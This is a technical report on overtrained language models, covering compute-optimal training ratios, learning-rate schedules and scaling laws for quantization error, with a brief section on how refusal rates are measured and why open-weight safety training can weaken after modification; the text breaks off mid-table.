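# Overtrained language models: sensitivity to weight changes and the durability of safety behaviour

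## What is an overtrained model, and what happens to its weights after pre-training?

An overtrained language model has been pre-trained on far more text than the compute-optimal amount for its size. Developers do this because a small model trained for a long time can match a larger one and costs less to run. Many of the models that people download and run on their own machines are overtrained.

An overtrained model's weights keep changing after pre-training. Its developer trains it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Engineers round its weights to fewer bits so that it fits on a laptop or phone, and users train it again on their own data. Since 2024, several research groups have reported that models trained for longer lose more ability when someone changes their weights in these ways, though the groups disagree about why. Researchers have hardly tested whether such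 models also lose their safety training more easily.

### Parameters, tokens and loss

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input text. The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million weights; a small model today has between a few hundred million and about ten billion. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) explains that a computer has to hold every weight in working memory, so the memory a model needs is the number of weights times the bits per weight. Eight billion weights take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits each.

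Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, the model receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The training procedure then shifts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the actual next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token, averaged over many tokens. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30, so a lower loss is better. Papers often report perplexity instead, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 7 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among seven tokens.

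### The compute-optimal ratio

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can therefore train a bigger model or use more text. To find the best split, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. They estimated the optimum in three ways, and each time found that model size and token count should grow in roughly equal proportion. By their estimate, a model with 1 billion parameters should get 20.2 billion tokens, and one with 10 billion should get 205 billion. The rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter comes from this work.

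DeepMind then tested the rule at full scale. Its earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, about one token per parameter. With the same compute, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. Chinchilla also had lower perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles (7.16 against 7.75), but DeepMind gave this result less weight because a model trained on four times as much text is more likely to have seen the test passages before.

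Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula to the final loss of their runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain for a perfect model, since text is never fully predictable. The second term penalises having too few parameters, and the third penalises having too little data. The fitted values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the formula gives a loss of about 2.16 at 160 billion tokens, the 20-to-1 point, and about 1.95 at 15 trillion tokens. Perplexity falls from 8.7 to 7.0, for 94 times the compute. A developer who wanted only the lowest loss for that compute would have trained a much larger model.

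But the rule leaves out what happens after training. It is optimal, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, only for minimizing training loss at a fixed training budget. Running a model costs about 2N operations for every token it reads or writes, so a smaller model saves money on each request for as long as anyone uses it. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, put this cost into the calculation. They fixed the loss that the developer wants to reach and looked for the N and D that minimize the total

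6N·D(training) + 2N·D(inference),

where the second D is the number of tokens the model will process over its working life. Suppose a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal model with 13 billion parameters and expects to process 2 trillion tokens. Training a model with 7 billion parameters for longer reaches the same quality and cuts total compute by 17%. At higher demand the saving grows: for the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion tokens of use, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times the data, which saves 28%. If the expected use is much smaller than the training set, the old ratio stays close to optimal.

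This only works if small models keep learning at extreme ratios, which was not tested in the original experiments. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models at ratios from 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and loss kept falling as the ratio increased. Only their smallest model, with 150 million parameters, was trained at 10,000; the larger ones stopped at 1,000 or lower. They also found that a formula fitted to runs at ordinary ratios overestimates the benefit of extra tokens at high ratios, so the 1.95 figure above is probably optimistic.

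### How far developers exceed it

When it released Llama 3, Meta (2024) put the compute-optimal amount of training data for an 8-billion-parameter model at about 200 billion tokens. It trained its own 8-billion-parameter model on over 15 trillion and reported that the model was still improving steadily at the end. Its technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), describes the smaller models as using extra training compute to reduce inference costs. Later models have been trained on even more tokens per parameter. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025), a fully documented model with 3 billion parameters, was trained on 11.2 trillion tokens. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-2.6B-Base*, released in August 2026 for use on phones and laptops, has 2.69 billion parameters and a training budget of 34 trillion tokens. The company trained the much smaller *LFM2.5-350M* on 28 trillion.

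| Model | Parameters | Pre-training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | about 1,900 |
| OLMo-1B | 1.2 billion | 3 trillion | about 2,500 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 3 billion | 11.2 trillion | about 3,700 |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 2.69 billion | 34 trillion | about 12,600 |
| LFM2.5-350M | 350 million | 28 trillion | 80,000 |

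OLMo-1B is small, with 1.2 billion parameters according to *Dolma* (2024), the paper on its training data. It matters more than its size suggests because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, released the training data and hundreds of intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). Reported token counts differ. *OLMo* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024) lists 2 trillion tokens for the model and adds that some OLMo models continued into a second pass over the same data. The final checkpoint studied in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) had seen 3 trillion.

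Whether a model is overtrained depends on its size as well as the number of tokens it was trained on. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes a family of Romanian models in five sizes, all trained on the same 131 billion tokens. The largest, with 6 billion parameters, was trained on 22 tokens per parameter, and the smallest, with 160 million, on 791.

"Overtrained" has two meanings. In this report, it describes a model trained on far more than the compute-optimal number of tokens. *BTLM-3B-8K* (2023) used "over-trained" this way, and its own model was trained on 627 billion tokens when the compute-optimal number was 54 billion. Some papers instead use the word for a model fine-tuned for too many steps, usually on a small dataset, until it memorized the examples. A model overtrained in the first sense was usually trained on most of its text only once or a few times, and the extra training makes the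 unmodified base model better.

### Learning-rate schedules

As a training run gets longer, the learning rate changes as well as the number of tokens. At every step, an algorithm called the optimizer moves each weight a little in a direction that should lower the loss, and the learning rate sets how far. Developers start the learning rate near zero, raise it over the first few thousand steps (the warmup), and lower it later so that the weights can settle. This last part is called decay, annealing or cooldown.

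For years the standard choice was the cosine schedule. After warmup the learning rate follows half a cosine wave from its peak down to a low final value. If the final value is zero, the rate after a fraction *t* of the run is

peak × ½(1 + cos πt).

A cosine schedule lowers the learning rate slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again at the end. Its length must be set in advance, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that the final loss is best when that length matches the number of training tokens. A checkpoint taken halfway through a long run is therefore worse than a model whose schedule ended at that point. They said this mismatch was partly why earlier scaling laws had favoured models too large for their data.

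The newer alternative is warmup-stable-decay, in which the learning rate stays at its peak for most of the run and then falls, usually in a straight line, over a short final phase. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 this way, with 2,000 warmup steps, a constant rate of 0.0002, and a linear decay to zero over the last 10% of steps. The learning rate in such a run is still at its peak at the 90% mark, whereas a cosine schedule has fallen to 50% of its peak by the halfway point and about 2% by the 90% mark. Developers like the method because they can start a decay from any point in the constant phase and get a finished model, so they don't have to fix the length of the run in advance. Some models use other schedules. OLMo-1B's learning rate fell linearly to a tenth of its peak over the whole run. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that a later model, OLMo 2 1B, used a schedule planned for 5 trillion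 tokens and cut off at 4 trillion, followed by a separate decay over 50 billion tokens of selected data.

In a run with a cosine or linear learning-rate schedule, the checkpoint trained on more tokens also has the lower learning rate, so a difference between two checkpoints could come from either.

### What happens to the weights afterwards

Pre-training produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Further training, called post-training, turns it into an assistant. Groeneveld and colleagues describe the usual two steps as fine-tuning on instructions paired with good responses, then training on human preferences, in which the model learns to favour the better of two responses. These steps include safety training, which uses examples of refusals and preferences for harmless responses. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-2.6B* announcement lists four stages, the last of which is reinforcement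 learning with a reward that includes a safety check. Post-training uses much less data than pre-training. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was pre-trained on 5.93 trillion tokens and post-trained on 45 billion, less than 1% as many.

Developers may also average several sets of weights. The released SmolLM3 is a weighted average of preference-trained weights (90%) and weights from an earlier stage (10%). Hugging Face used this mixture to recover performance on long texts.

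After release, four other kinds of change are common:

- Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. The model takes up less memory and usually runs faster, since the speed of generating text depends largely on how quickly the hardware can fetch the weights.
- Pruning sets weights to zero, or removes whole blocks of them. The simplest method removes the weights closest to zero; better ones estimate how much each weight contributes to the output.
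- Editing changes a single fact, such as who holds an office, by altering a small part of the network and leaving the rest alone.
- Users fine-tune models on their own documents, languages or tasks. They may update all the weights or, more cheaply, train a small set of additional ones.

In each case, the weights change from θ to θ + δ. The damage is the rise in loss, L(θ + δ) − L(θ), which depends on both the size of δ and how steeply the loss rises around θ. The claim that overtrained models are more sensitive means that the loss rises more steeply around their weights, so the same δ should raise the loss more in a model trained on more tokens. In practice, the size of δ can also differ between models, so a study that does not control for it cannot show whether greater damage comes from greater sensitivity or a larger δ.

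### A worked example of rounding

For example, the weights 0.31, −0.12, 0.07 and −0.50 can be quantized to four bits with one shared scale. Four bits allow 16 codes, and a symmetric grid uses 15 of them, the whole numbers from −7 to 7. The scale is the largest absolute weight divided by 7, which is 0.50 / 7 = 0.0714. Quantizing a weight means dividing it by the scale and rounding to the nearest whole number. Multiplying that number by the scale converts it back to a real value for use.

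| Original weight | Divided by scale | Stored as | Value in use | Rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 4.34 | 4 | 0.286 | −0.024 |
| −0.12 | −1.68 | −2 | −0.143 | −0.023 |
| 0.07 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.071 | +0.001 |
| −0.50 | −7.00 | −7 | −0.500 | 0 |

The rounding error is at most half the scale, which is 0.036 here. With 3 bits, the grid runs only from −3 to 3, so the scale rises to 0.167 and 0.07 becomes zero. One unusually large weight also raises the scale. If the last weight were −2.00, the 4-bit scale would be 0.286, and both −0.12 and 0.07 would become zero.

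This is why practical methods use a separate scale for each group of neighbouring weights, rather than one for a whole layer. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) gives 128 weights as a typical group size, and the 4-bit conversion on the model page *SmolLM3 3B* uses 32. Smaller groups make rounding more accurate but require more scales. If each scale takes 16 bits, a group size of 128 adds an eighth of a bit per weight and a group size of 32 adds half a bit.

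Rounding every weight to the nearest value does not always give the most accurate output. If the four weights each multiply an input of 1, the correct sum is −0.240, but the rounded weights give −0.286, an error of 0.046. Storing −0.12 as −1 instead of −2 increases that weight's own error but changes the sum to −0.214, an error of only 0.026. Modern methods therefore run sample text through the model and choose the quantized weights that best preserve each layer's output. GPTQ rounds a layer's weights in sequence and adjusts those it has not yet rounded to compensate for the error so far. AWQ uses the sample text to find the weights that multiply the largest inputs, and rescales them before rounding so that they lose less precision.

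Rounding error is the difference between the old and new weights, and quantization error is the resulting increase in the model's loss. Small rounding errors can produce a large quantization error if the loss is sensitive to them. How much quantization hurts performance in practice varies a good deal. The page for *LFM2.5 230M*, a very small model, reports that quantizing to 4 bits saved 89 megabytes and lowered its score on an instruction-following test by about 7 points.

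### Safety behaviour and how researchers score it

Safety behaviour is anything a developer trains into a model to prevent harm. Most studies measure only one part of it, the refusal of harmful requests, because refusals are easy to count. Researchers give the model a fixed set of harmful requests and record the share it refuses. Many papers instead report the share it complies with and call this the attack success rate, even when the test involves no attack.

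The simplest way to count refusals is to search responses for stock phrases such as "I cannot help". This miscounts when a model apologizes and then complies, or declines in words that are not on the list. Most recent work uses a second language model, or a classifier trained for the purpose, to judge whether the response would really help with the harmful request. The choice of method matters most for damaged models. If heavy quantization makes a model produce gibberish on 10 of 100 harmful requests that it used to refuse, a phrase search counts 10 lost refusals, while a judge that checks for usable help counts none. A careful study also tests harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones. Meta listed a lower rate of false refusals among the improvements in Llama 3.

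Refusals trained into a model matter more when its weights are open, meaning anyone can download them. A company that runs its model on its own servers controls every change to it, can filter requests and responses, and can withdraw a version that turns out to be unsafe. A developer loses those options once it publishes the weights. Meta released a separate filter alongside Llama 3, but users can leave it out. Many developers also want people to modify their models. Liquid AI, for example, invites users in its announcement to "download, fine-tune, and deploy without restrictions". Some users will remove the refusals on purpose, and others may weaken them by accident when they quantize the model or fine-tune it on harmless data.

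General ability and safety behaviour therefore need separate measurements. Perplexity and benchmark scores measure what the model learned from trillions of tokens of pre-training, while refusal rates measure something it learned afterwards from a tiny fraction of that data volume. Modifying a model can lower its refusal rate without lowering its benchmark scores, or the reverse. The evidence that sensitivity grows with pre-training comes almost entirely from measurements of general ability. Springer and colleagues, for instance, judged their modified models by perplexity and by tests of reasoning, knowledge and instruction following, which do not measure how often the models would still refuse.

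## Does quantization cost a model more when it has seen more tokens?

Three research groups measured quantization error at different numbers of pre-training tokens, and all three found that the error rises with the number of tokens. They estimate that doubling the tokens raises the error by 42 to 45% for weights rounded after training, and by about 12% for models trained with 4-bit weights from the start.

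### A formula for the error

For *Scaling Laws for Precision*, Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) trained models with 30, 60, 110 and 220 million parameters on 1.5, 3, 6, 13 and 26 billion tokens. They trained only two of the sizes on 26 billion tokens, because of the cost. The models use OLMo's design and its public training dataset, Dolma. The smallest model was trained on up to about 870 tokens per parameter, well above the compute-optimal 20.

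After training each model in 16 bits, the group quantized its weights with GPTQ and recorded how much the loss rose. The error grew with the token count at every model size. For the same number of tokens, larger models lost less, and each bit removed multiplied the damage. The group fitted this formula to the results:

δ(N, D, P) = C · (D^gD / N^gN) · e^(−P/g)

| Symbol | Meaning | Fitted value |
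|---|---|---|
| δ | Quantization error, the rise in loss | |
| N | Parameters, leaving out the table that converts tokens to vectors | |
| D | Pre-training tokens | |
| P | Bits per weight after quantization | |
| C | Overall scale of the error | 0.0598 |
| gD | How fast the error grows with tokens | 0.5068 |
| gN | How fast the error shrinks with model size | 0.3439 |
| g | How slowly the error shrinks as bits are added | 0.5907 |

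With these constants, doubling the tokens multiplies the error by 1.42, doubling the parameters multiplies it by 0.79, and removing one bit multiplies it by 5.4. The formula accounts for 97% of the variation in the measured errors, and the same pattern appeared when the group replaced GPTQ with AWQ or rounding to the nearest value.

Tokens per parameter is only an approximate guide to how well a model will quantize. Kumar and colleagues read the formula as roughly a power law in this ratio because gD and gN are similar, but the two are not equal. If a developer makes a model ten times larger and trains it on ten times as much text, the ratio stays the same but the formula gives a 46% larger error.

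### The critical token count

More pre-training lowers the original model's loss but raises the quantization error. Each extra token lowers the loss by less, so at some point the error starts to grow faster than the loss falls, and further pre-training makes the quantized model worse.

To find that point, add the error to the ordinary loss law. The loss of the quantized model is

E + A/N^α + B/D^β + K·D^gD, where K = C · e^(−P/g) / N^gN.

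Only the last two terms depend on D. Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives

−β·B·D^(−β−1) + gD·K·D^(gD−1) = 0.

Multiplying by D^(β+1) and rearranging gives D^(gD+β) = β·B / (gD·K). Substituting K and solving for D gives the critical token count:

D_crit = [β · B · N^gN · e^(P/g) / (gD · C)]^(1/(gD+β))

Kumar and colleagues fitted B = 18,060 and β = 0.4965 to their own runs. Take their 30-million-parameter model, quantized to 3 bits:

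- β·B is 8,967.
- N^gN is 373.
- e^(P/g) is 161.
- gD·C is 0.0303.

The expression in brackets comes to about 1.77 × 10^10. The outer exponent, 1/1.0033, lowers the result slightly, to 16 billion tokens or about 550 per parameter. This is within the range the group tested, and in the experiments, the loss after low-bit quantization also rose as the group added data to the most heavily overtrained models.

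The next table follows the two competing terms for this model.

| Tokens | Data term, B/D^β | Quantization error at 3 bits | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.502 | 0.045 | 0.547 |
| 6 billion | 0.252 | 0.090 | 0.342 |
| 16 billion | 0.153 | 0.150 | 0.303 |
| 26 billion | 0.122 | 0.190 | 0.311 |
| 100 billion | 0.062 | 0.375 | 0.438 |

The quantized model's loss barely changes between 16 and 26 billion tokens, so a developer who slightly overshoots the critical point loses little. The harm becomes serious only at several times the critical point. Quantization cancels part of the benefit of extra data well before then. Between 6 and 16 billion tokens, the original model's loss falls by 0.099, while the quantized model's falls by only 0.039.

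The 16 billion figure is only a rough estimate. For readability, the published formula omits an offset of 1.1277 inside the exponential, which appears in the group's list of constants. Including the offset changes the critical count by a factor of about three.

Model size and bit width move the critical point very differently. Doubling the parameters raises it by 27%, while one more bit raises it 5.4 times. The same constants, again without the offset, give these values:

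| Parameters | 3 bits | 4 bits | 5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 16 billion | 89 billion | 480 billion |
| 220 million | 32 billion | 175 billion | 950 billion |
| 8 billion | 110 billion | 600 billion | 3.2 trillion |

At 8 bits, even the 30-million-parameter model would need about 76 trillion tokens to reach its critical point. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the effect is irrelevant at 8 bits. For models trained on far more than 1,000 tokens per parameter, they expect it to become noticeable at about 5 bits and to dominate below that.

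The bottom row is doubtful. It implies that Llama-3-8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would have been a better 4-bit model if Meta had stopped training at 600 billion. But with 8 billion parameters, it is 36 times the size of the largest model in the fit. Kumar and colleagues say that their constants depend on the architecture and data and are unlikely to be useful elsewhere, and they ask readers to rely on the trends.

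The group also looked for the lowest loss after quantization at a given running cost, which they measured as parameters times bits, treating pre-training as free. Without quantization error, training on more tokens would always be better. With it, the best token count is finite and grows with the running budget, because a larger model can train on more data before quantization hurts it. The calculation by Sardana and colleagues, which favoured small models trained for a long time, did not include quantization error.

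### The Pythia checkpoints

Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2025) reached a similar formula using larger models in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*. They posted the paper in November 2024, the same month as Kumar and colleagues, and presented it at the ACL conference in 2025. They used existing checkpoints from Pythia, a family of open models with checkpoints available from throughout pre-training. They took 20 checkpoints from each of six model sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and quantized each checkpoint to 2, 3 and 4 bits with GPTQ. Including tests of other methods and models, the study covers more than 1,500 quantized checkpoints.

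The last checkpoint they used had been trained on 206 billion tokens. Pythia's training continued to 300 billion, but the training text probably began to repeat at about 206 billion, and they wanted to avoid that complication.

Fitted to the token count alone, the error grows as D^0.5316, so doubling the tokens raises it by 45%. The full formula is

δ(N, D, P) = 0.017 · D^0.5251 / (N^0.2261 · P^5.4967).

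The token exponent in the Pythia formula is close to the 0.5068 that Kumar and colleagues reported, although the two groups used different models, data and sizes. In Kumar and colleagues' formula, each lost bit multiplies the error by 5.4, but in the Pythia formula, going from 4 bits to 3 multiplies it by 4.9 and going from 3 to 2 multiplies it by 9.3.

Ouyang and colleagues obtained nearly the same results on Wikipedia articles as on general web text, and saw similar trends with AWQ and with bitsandbytes, another common quantization tool. They also report that the same form of the formula works for Llama and Qwen models when its constants are refitted.

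They then suggest using quantization error to judge whether a model has been trained enough. Early in training, the weights change a lot between checkpoints, so the model has to tolerate imprecise weights. Later the changes become tiny, and the model comes to depend on the exact values. They argue that if 4-bit rounding does almost no harm, the model has not yet used the precision available to it and is probably undertrained.

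They use an error of 0.2 as one possible threshold. An error of that size lowers the probability a model gives to the correct next token by about a fifth. The table shows their estimates of how many tokens a model must be trained on before 4-bit quantization causes that much error.

| Parameters | Tokens for a 4-bit error of 0.2 |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| 7 billion | 4.5 trillion |
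| 70 billion | 17 trillion |
| 405 billion | 48 trillion |

This measure works only if the number of tokens causes the error. The optimizer's learning rate also determines how much the weights change between checkpoints, so the learning-rate schedule could explain the shrinking changes as much as the amount of training does. The result also depends on the chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the figure for a 7-billion-parameter model rises from 4.5 to 18 trillion tokens.

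Ouyang and colleagues extended the formula to 100 trillion tokens, which they expected some models to reach in 2025 or 2026. They predict that quantizing to 2 or 3 bits would severely damage models trained on that many tokens, especially smaller ones, and that the worst affected would do worse than random guessing. However, 100 trillion is almost 500 times the largest token count used to fit the formula. They acknowledge that they need checkpoints trained on more tokens, and that modern models go through several stages of training, which may change how they respond to quantization.

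### Models that train with low precision

A developer can also use quantization-aware training, which applies the rounding during training so that the model learns weights that still work when rounded. At each step, the model computes its output with rounded weights, while the optimizer updates a more precise copy. Kumar and colleagues found that models trained at lower precision lose less performance when someone later quantizes them further.

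In *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether quantization error still grows with the number of training tokens when models are trained with quantization. They did 268 training runs, using models with 74 to 595 million parameters and 10 to 100 billion tokens. They compared each low-precision model with an otherwise identical model trained in 16 bits on the same data, and defined quantization error as the difference in loss.

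In the main runs, both the weights and the activations (the intermediate values that pass between layers) were rounded to 4 bits. Increasing the training data from 10 to 100 billion tokens raised the error by 22% on average. The error rose by 43% when only the weights were rounded and by 12% when only the activations were, so longer training increased the error from rounding weights more.

Their formula is

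δ(N, D, G) = k · D^gD · (log₂G)^gG / N^gN,

where G is the number of values that share one scale, and k, gD, gG and gN are fitted constants. For 4-bit weights, gD is 0.161, less than a third of the exponent for rounding after training. Leaving the token count out of the formula raised its average prediction error for 4-bit weights from 5.2% to 13.8%, so the effect is small but clearly present. The formula also gave accurate predictions for models with 973 million parameters trained on 100 and 200 billion tokens, which the group had left out of the fit.

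The total loss of these models kept falling as they saw more data, even though the gap to their 16-bit counterparts widened. For a model with 595 million parameters and 4-bit weights in groups of 128, the derivation above puts the critical point at more than 100 trillion tokens with the constants of Chen and colleagues, and at about 250 billion with those of Kumar and colleagues for rounding after training. Each figure depends on its own fit, but they differ by a factor of several hundred, which is too much to come from small errors in the constants. At least at 4 bits, training with rounded weights in practice prevents extra data from making the model worse.

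Ouyang and colleagues saw a similar delay in a smaller test with BitNet, a design whose weights can only be −1, 0 or 1. They trained BitNet models with 120 million and 1.2 billion parameters, along with a 16-bit version of each. Both BitNet models kept up with their 16-bit versions at first but then fell behind, the larger one later than the smaller.

Researchers disagree on how to describe the penalty when training itself runs at low precision. *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (Kim, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compares the published formulas. Among the earlier ones for low-precision training, only the formula from Chen and colleagues has a separate error term that grows with the token count. Kim and colleagues propose fixed error terms instead. They argue that weights can keep jumping between two rounded values however long training lasts, which leaves an error that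 more data cannot remove.

In their tests, with models of up to 910 million parameters, this formula predicted the loss of larger or longer runs better than an earlier formula without the fixed terms. They did not test it against Chen and colleagues' formula, and their own runs covered a narrow range, from 12.8 to 35.8 billion tokens. They also rounded the gradients, the values the optimizer uses to change the weights, whereas Chen and colleagues left the gradients at full precision. The two sets of results therefore do not directly contradict each other, but they leave open how the error behaves over much longer low-precision runs.

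### Llama 2 and Llama 3

Outside controlled experiments, people often cite Meta's Llama models as evidence, because Meta trained each generation on more text than the last. *An Empirical Study of LLaMA3 Quantization* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports the models' perplexity on Wikipedia articles before and after quantization. The table shows the results for 3-bit GPTQ with groups of 128 weights. The last column is the logarithm of the ratio of the two perplexities.

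| Model | Tokens | Perplexity at 16 bits | Perplexity at 3 bits | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1-7B | 1 trillion | 5.7 | 6.6 | 0.15 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2 trillion | 5.5 | 6.3 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3-8B | 15 trillion | 6.1 | 8.2 | 0.30 |

Quantization degraded Llama 3 about twice as much as Llama 2, which fits the claim that it does more harm to models trained on more tokens. But it degraded Llama 2 no more than Llama 1, even though Llama 2 was trained on twice as many tokens and both post-training formulas predict an increase of over 40%.

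The generations differ in more than their token counts. For Llama 3, Meta used new data and a new training recipe, changed the attention layers of the small model, and enlarged the vocabulary from 32,000 tokens to 128,000. A Llama 3 token covers more text on average, so the same rise in loss per word is a larger rise in loss per token. Any of these changes could account for part of the difference in how much quantization degrades the models.

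The choice of quantization method matters at least as much. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, ran several model families through one testing pipeline. They report retention, the share of a model's benchmark performance above random guessing that survives quantization. Their tests include SpQR, a method that keeps the weights most damaged by rounding at higher precision. These are the results at 3 bits:

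| Method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to nearest | 60.0% | 39.3% | 40.0% | 37.9% |
| AWQ | 72.6% | 73.4% | 83.9% | 82.7% |
| GPTQ | 81.6% | 67.5% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| SpQR | 89.2% | 88.5% | 91.6% | 91.2% |

With simple rounding, the three newer models do much worse than Llama 2, as the formulas predict. With GPTQ, Llama 3 is still 14 points behind Llama 2, but with SpQR the gap shrinks to less than one point, and with AWQ Llama 3 is slightly ahead. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens and Qwen3 on 36 trillion, both more than Llama 3, yet both Qwen models match or beat Llama 2 with every method except simple rounding. The apparent effect of token count in this table therefore depends heavily on which method and which pair of models one compares.

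The Llama 3 measurements are more useful for checking the extrapolations. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the Pythia formula predicts an error of about 0.4 at 4 bits and 1.9 at 3 bits. The perplexities Huang and colleagues report for GPTQ imply actual errors of about 0.06 at 4 bits and 0.30 at 3 bits with groups of 128, and 0.14 and 0.76 without groups. The predicted errors are more than six times the actual ones with groups and 2.5 to 3 times without them. Under the 0.2 threshold, the 4-bit results would even class Llama-3-8B as undertrained, although it was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter.

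### Small models, cosine schedules and unfinished runs

The controlled studies are better evidence than the Llama comparison because they vary the token count while keeping the architecture and data fixed, but they share some features that could mislead.

| Study | Parameters | Tokens | Highest tokens per parameter | Token exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 30–220 million | 1.5–26 billion | about 870 | 0.51 |
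| Ouyang and colleagues (Pythia) | 160 million–12 billion | 1–206 billion | about 1,300 | 0.53 |
| Chen and colleagues (4-bit weights) | 74–595 million | 10–100 billion | about 1,350 | 0.16 |

The high ratios all come from very small models. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia model had seen only 17 tokens per parameter at the last checkpoint in the study, so it was not overtrained. None of the three fits includes a model with billions of parameters trained on thousands of tokens per parameter, though most of the small models people now download and quantize are of this kind. Smaller models are also easier to damage in general. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model kept 31% of its performance after 3-bit GPTQ, while the 14-billion-parameter model kept 88%.

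All three studies also used models trained with a cosine learning-rate schedule. With this schedule, a longer run includes more steps at a low learning rate as well as more tokens. Kumar and colleagues found the same trend with a linear schedule, which they tested only on the 30-million-parameter model. But a linear schedule also lowers the rate over the whole run, so this result does not show whether the extra tokens or the extra low-rate steps are responsible. Chen and colleagues varied the peak learning rate eightfold in one 145-million-parameter model and saw almost no change in the error, but they tested only quantization-aware training and did not change the shape of the schedule.

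Another weakness of the Pythia results is that the checkpoints come from the middle of runs planned for 300 billion tokens, so the learning rate differs between them. It fell from near its peak in the early checkpoints to roughly a third of that by 206 billion tokens. Kumar and colleagues and Chen and colleagues avoided this by training a separate model for each token count. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues warn against comparing mid-run checkpoints, and attribute most of the reported rise in quantization damage to the learning-rate schedule instead of the amount of data.

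## Is the token count to blame, or the learning-rate schedule?

The learning-rate schedule accounts for much of the rise in quantization error that earlier studies attributed to token count. The error jumps when the learning rate falls at the end of training, and in one small model it reached a similar level whether the rate fell after 12 billion tokens or 100 billion. But the error still grew in experiments with several times as many tokens per parameter, so the schedule is probably not the whole explanation.

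### Tokens and learning rate change together

Comparing mid-run checkpoints, such as those from Pythia, mixes the effect of the token count with that of the learning rate. Between a quarter and three quarters of the way through a run with a cosine schedule, the token count triples while the learning rate falls from 85% of its peak to 15%.

Kumar and colleagues avoided this problem by training a separate run to completion for each token count, but their longer runs still included more training at a low learning rate. If a cosine schedule ends at zero, the learning rate is below a tenth of its peak for the last fifth of the run. That is about 0.3 billion tokens in a run of 1.5 billion, and about 5.3 billion in a run of 26 billion.

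A warmup-stable-decay schedule makes it easier to separate the effects of token count and learning rate, because the model can train on trillions of tokens at a constant learning rate. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues used such runs in their paper, posted in October 2025 and presented at ICLR 2026.

### Six families of open models

The group used GPTQ to quantize hundreds of checkpoints from six open model families (OLMo, OLMo 2, SmolLM3, Apertus, Open-sci and Amber) to 3 and 4 bits. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, and the longest training run covered 15 trillion tokens. They reported quantization error as the increase in loss as a proportion of the original loss, so a rise from 2.0 to 2.1 counts as 5%.

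SmolLM3 shows the pattern most clearly. Its quantization error rose quickly at the start of training, then stayed nearly flat for trillions of tokens while the learning rate was constant. When the learning rate began to fall, after about 10 trillion tokens, the error rose much more than at any earlier point, even though the unquantized model's loss improved over the same period. A 1.3-billion-parameter Open-sci model trained on 1 trillion tokens behaved the same way.

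The OLMo 2 models were trained in two phases. In the first, which lasted 4 to 6 trillion tokens, the learning rate followed a cosine schedule and the error rose slowly. In the second, the learning rate fell steeply in a straight line and the error rose sharply. The developers also switched to selected high-quality text for the second phase, so these models alone cannot show whether the learning rate or the new data caused the sharp rise.

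The results for Amber and Apertus were harder to interpret. Amber's loss spiked briefly during training. The unquantized model recovered, but the 4-bit error rose sharply for reasons the group could not identify. Apertus had very large, fluctuating errors from the beginning, which may be due to a numerical problem in the weights or the quantization. In both families, the error still increased as the learning rate fell.

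Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also tested SmolLM3 on 12 benchmarks. The drop in accuracy from 3-bit quantization fluctuated more than the loss did, but it also grew as the learning rate fell.

### SmolLM3 after pre-training

People usually quantize a finished assistant, not a base model, so the later stages of training matter as well. The group measured 3-bit error after each stage of SmolLM3's development:

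| Stage | Effect on quantization error |
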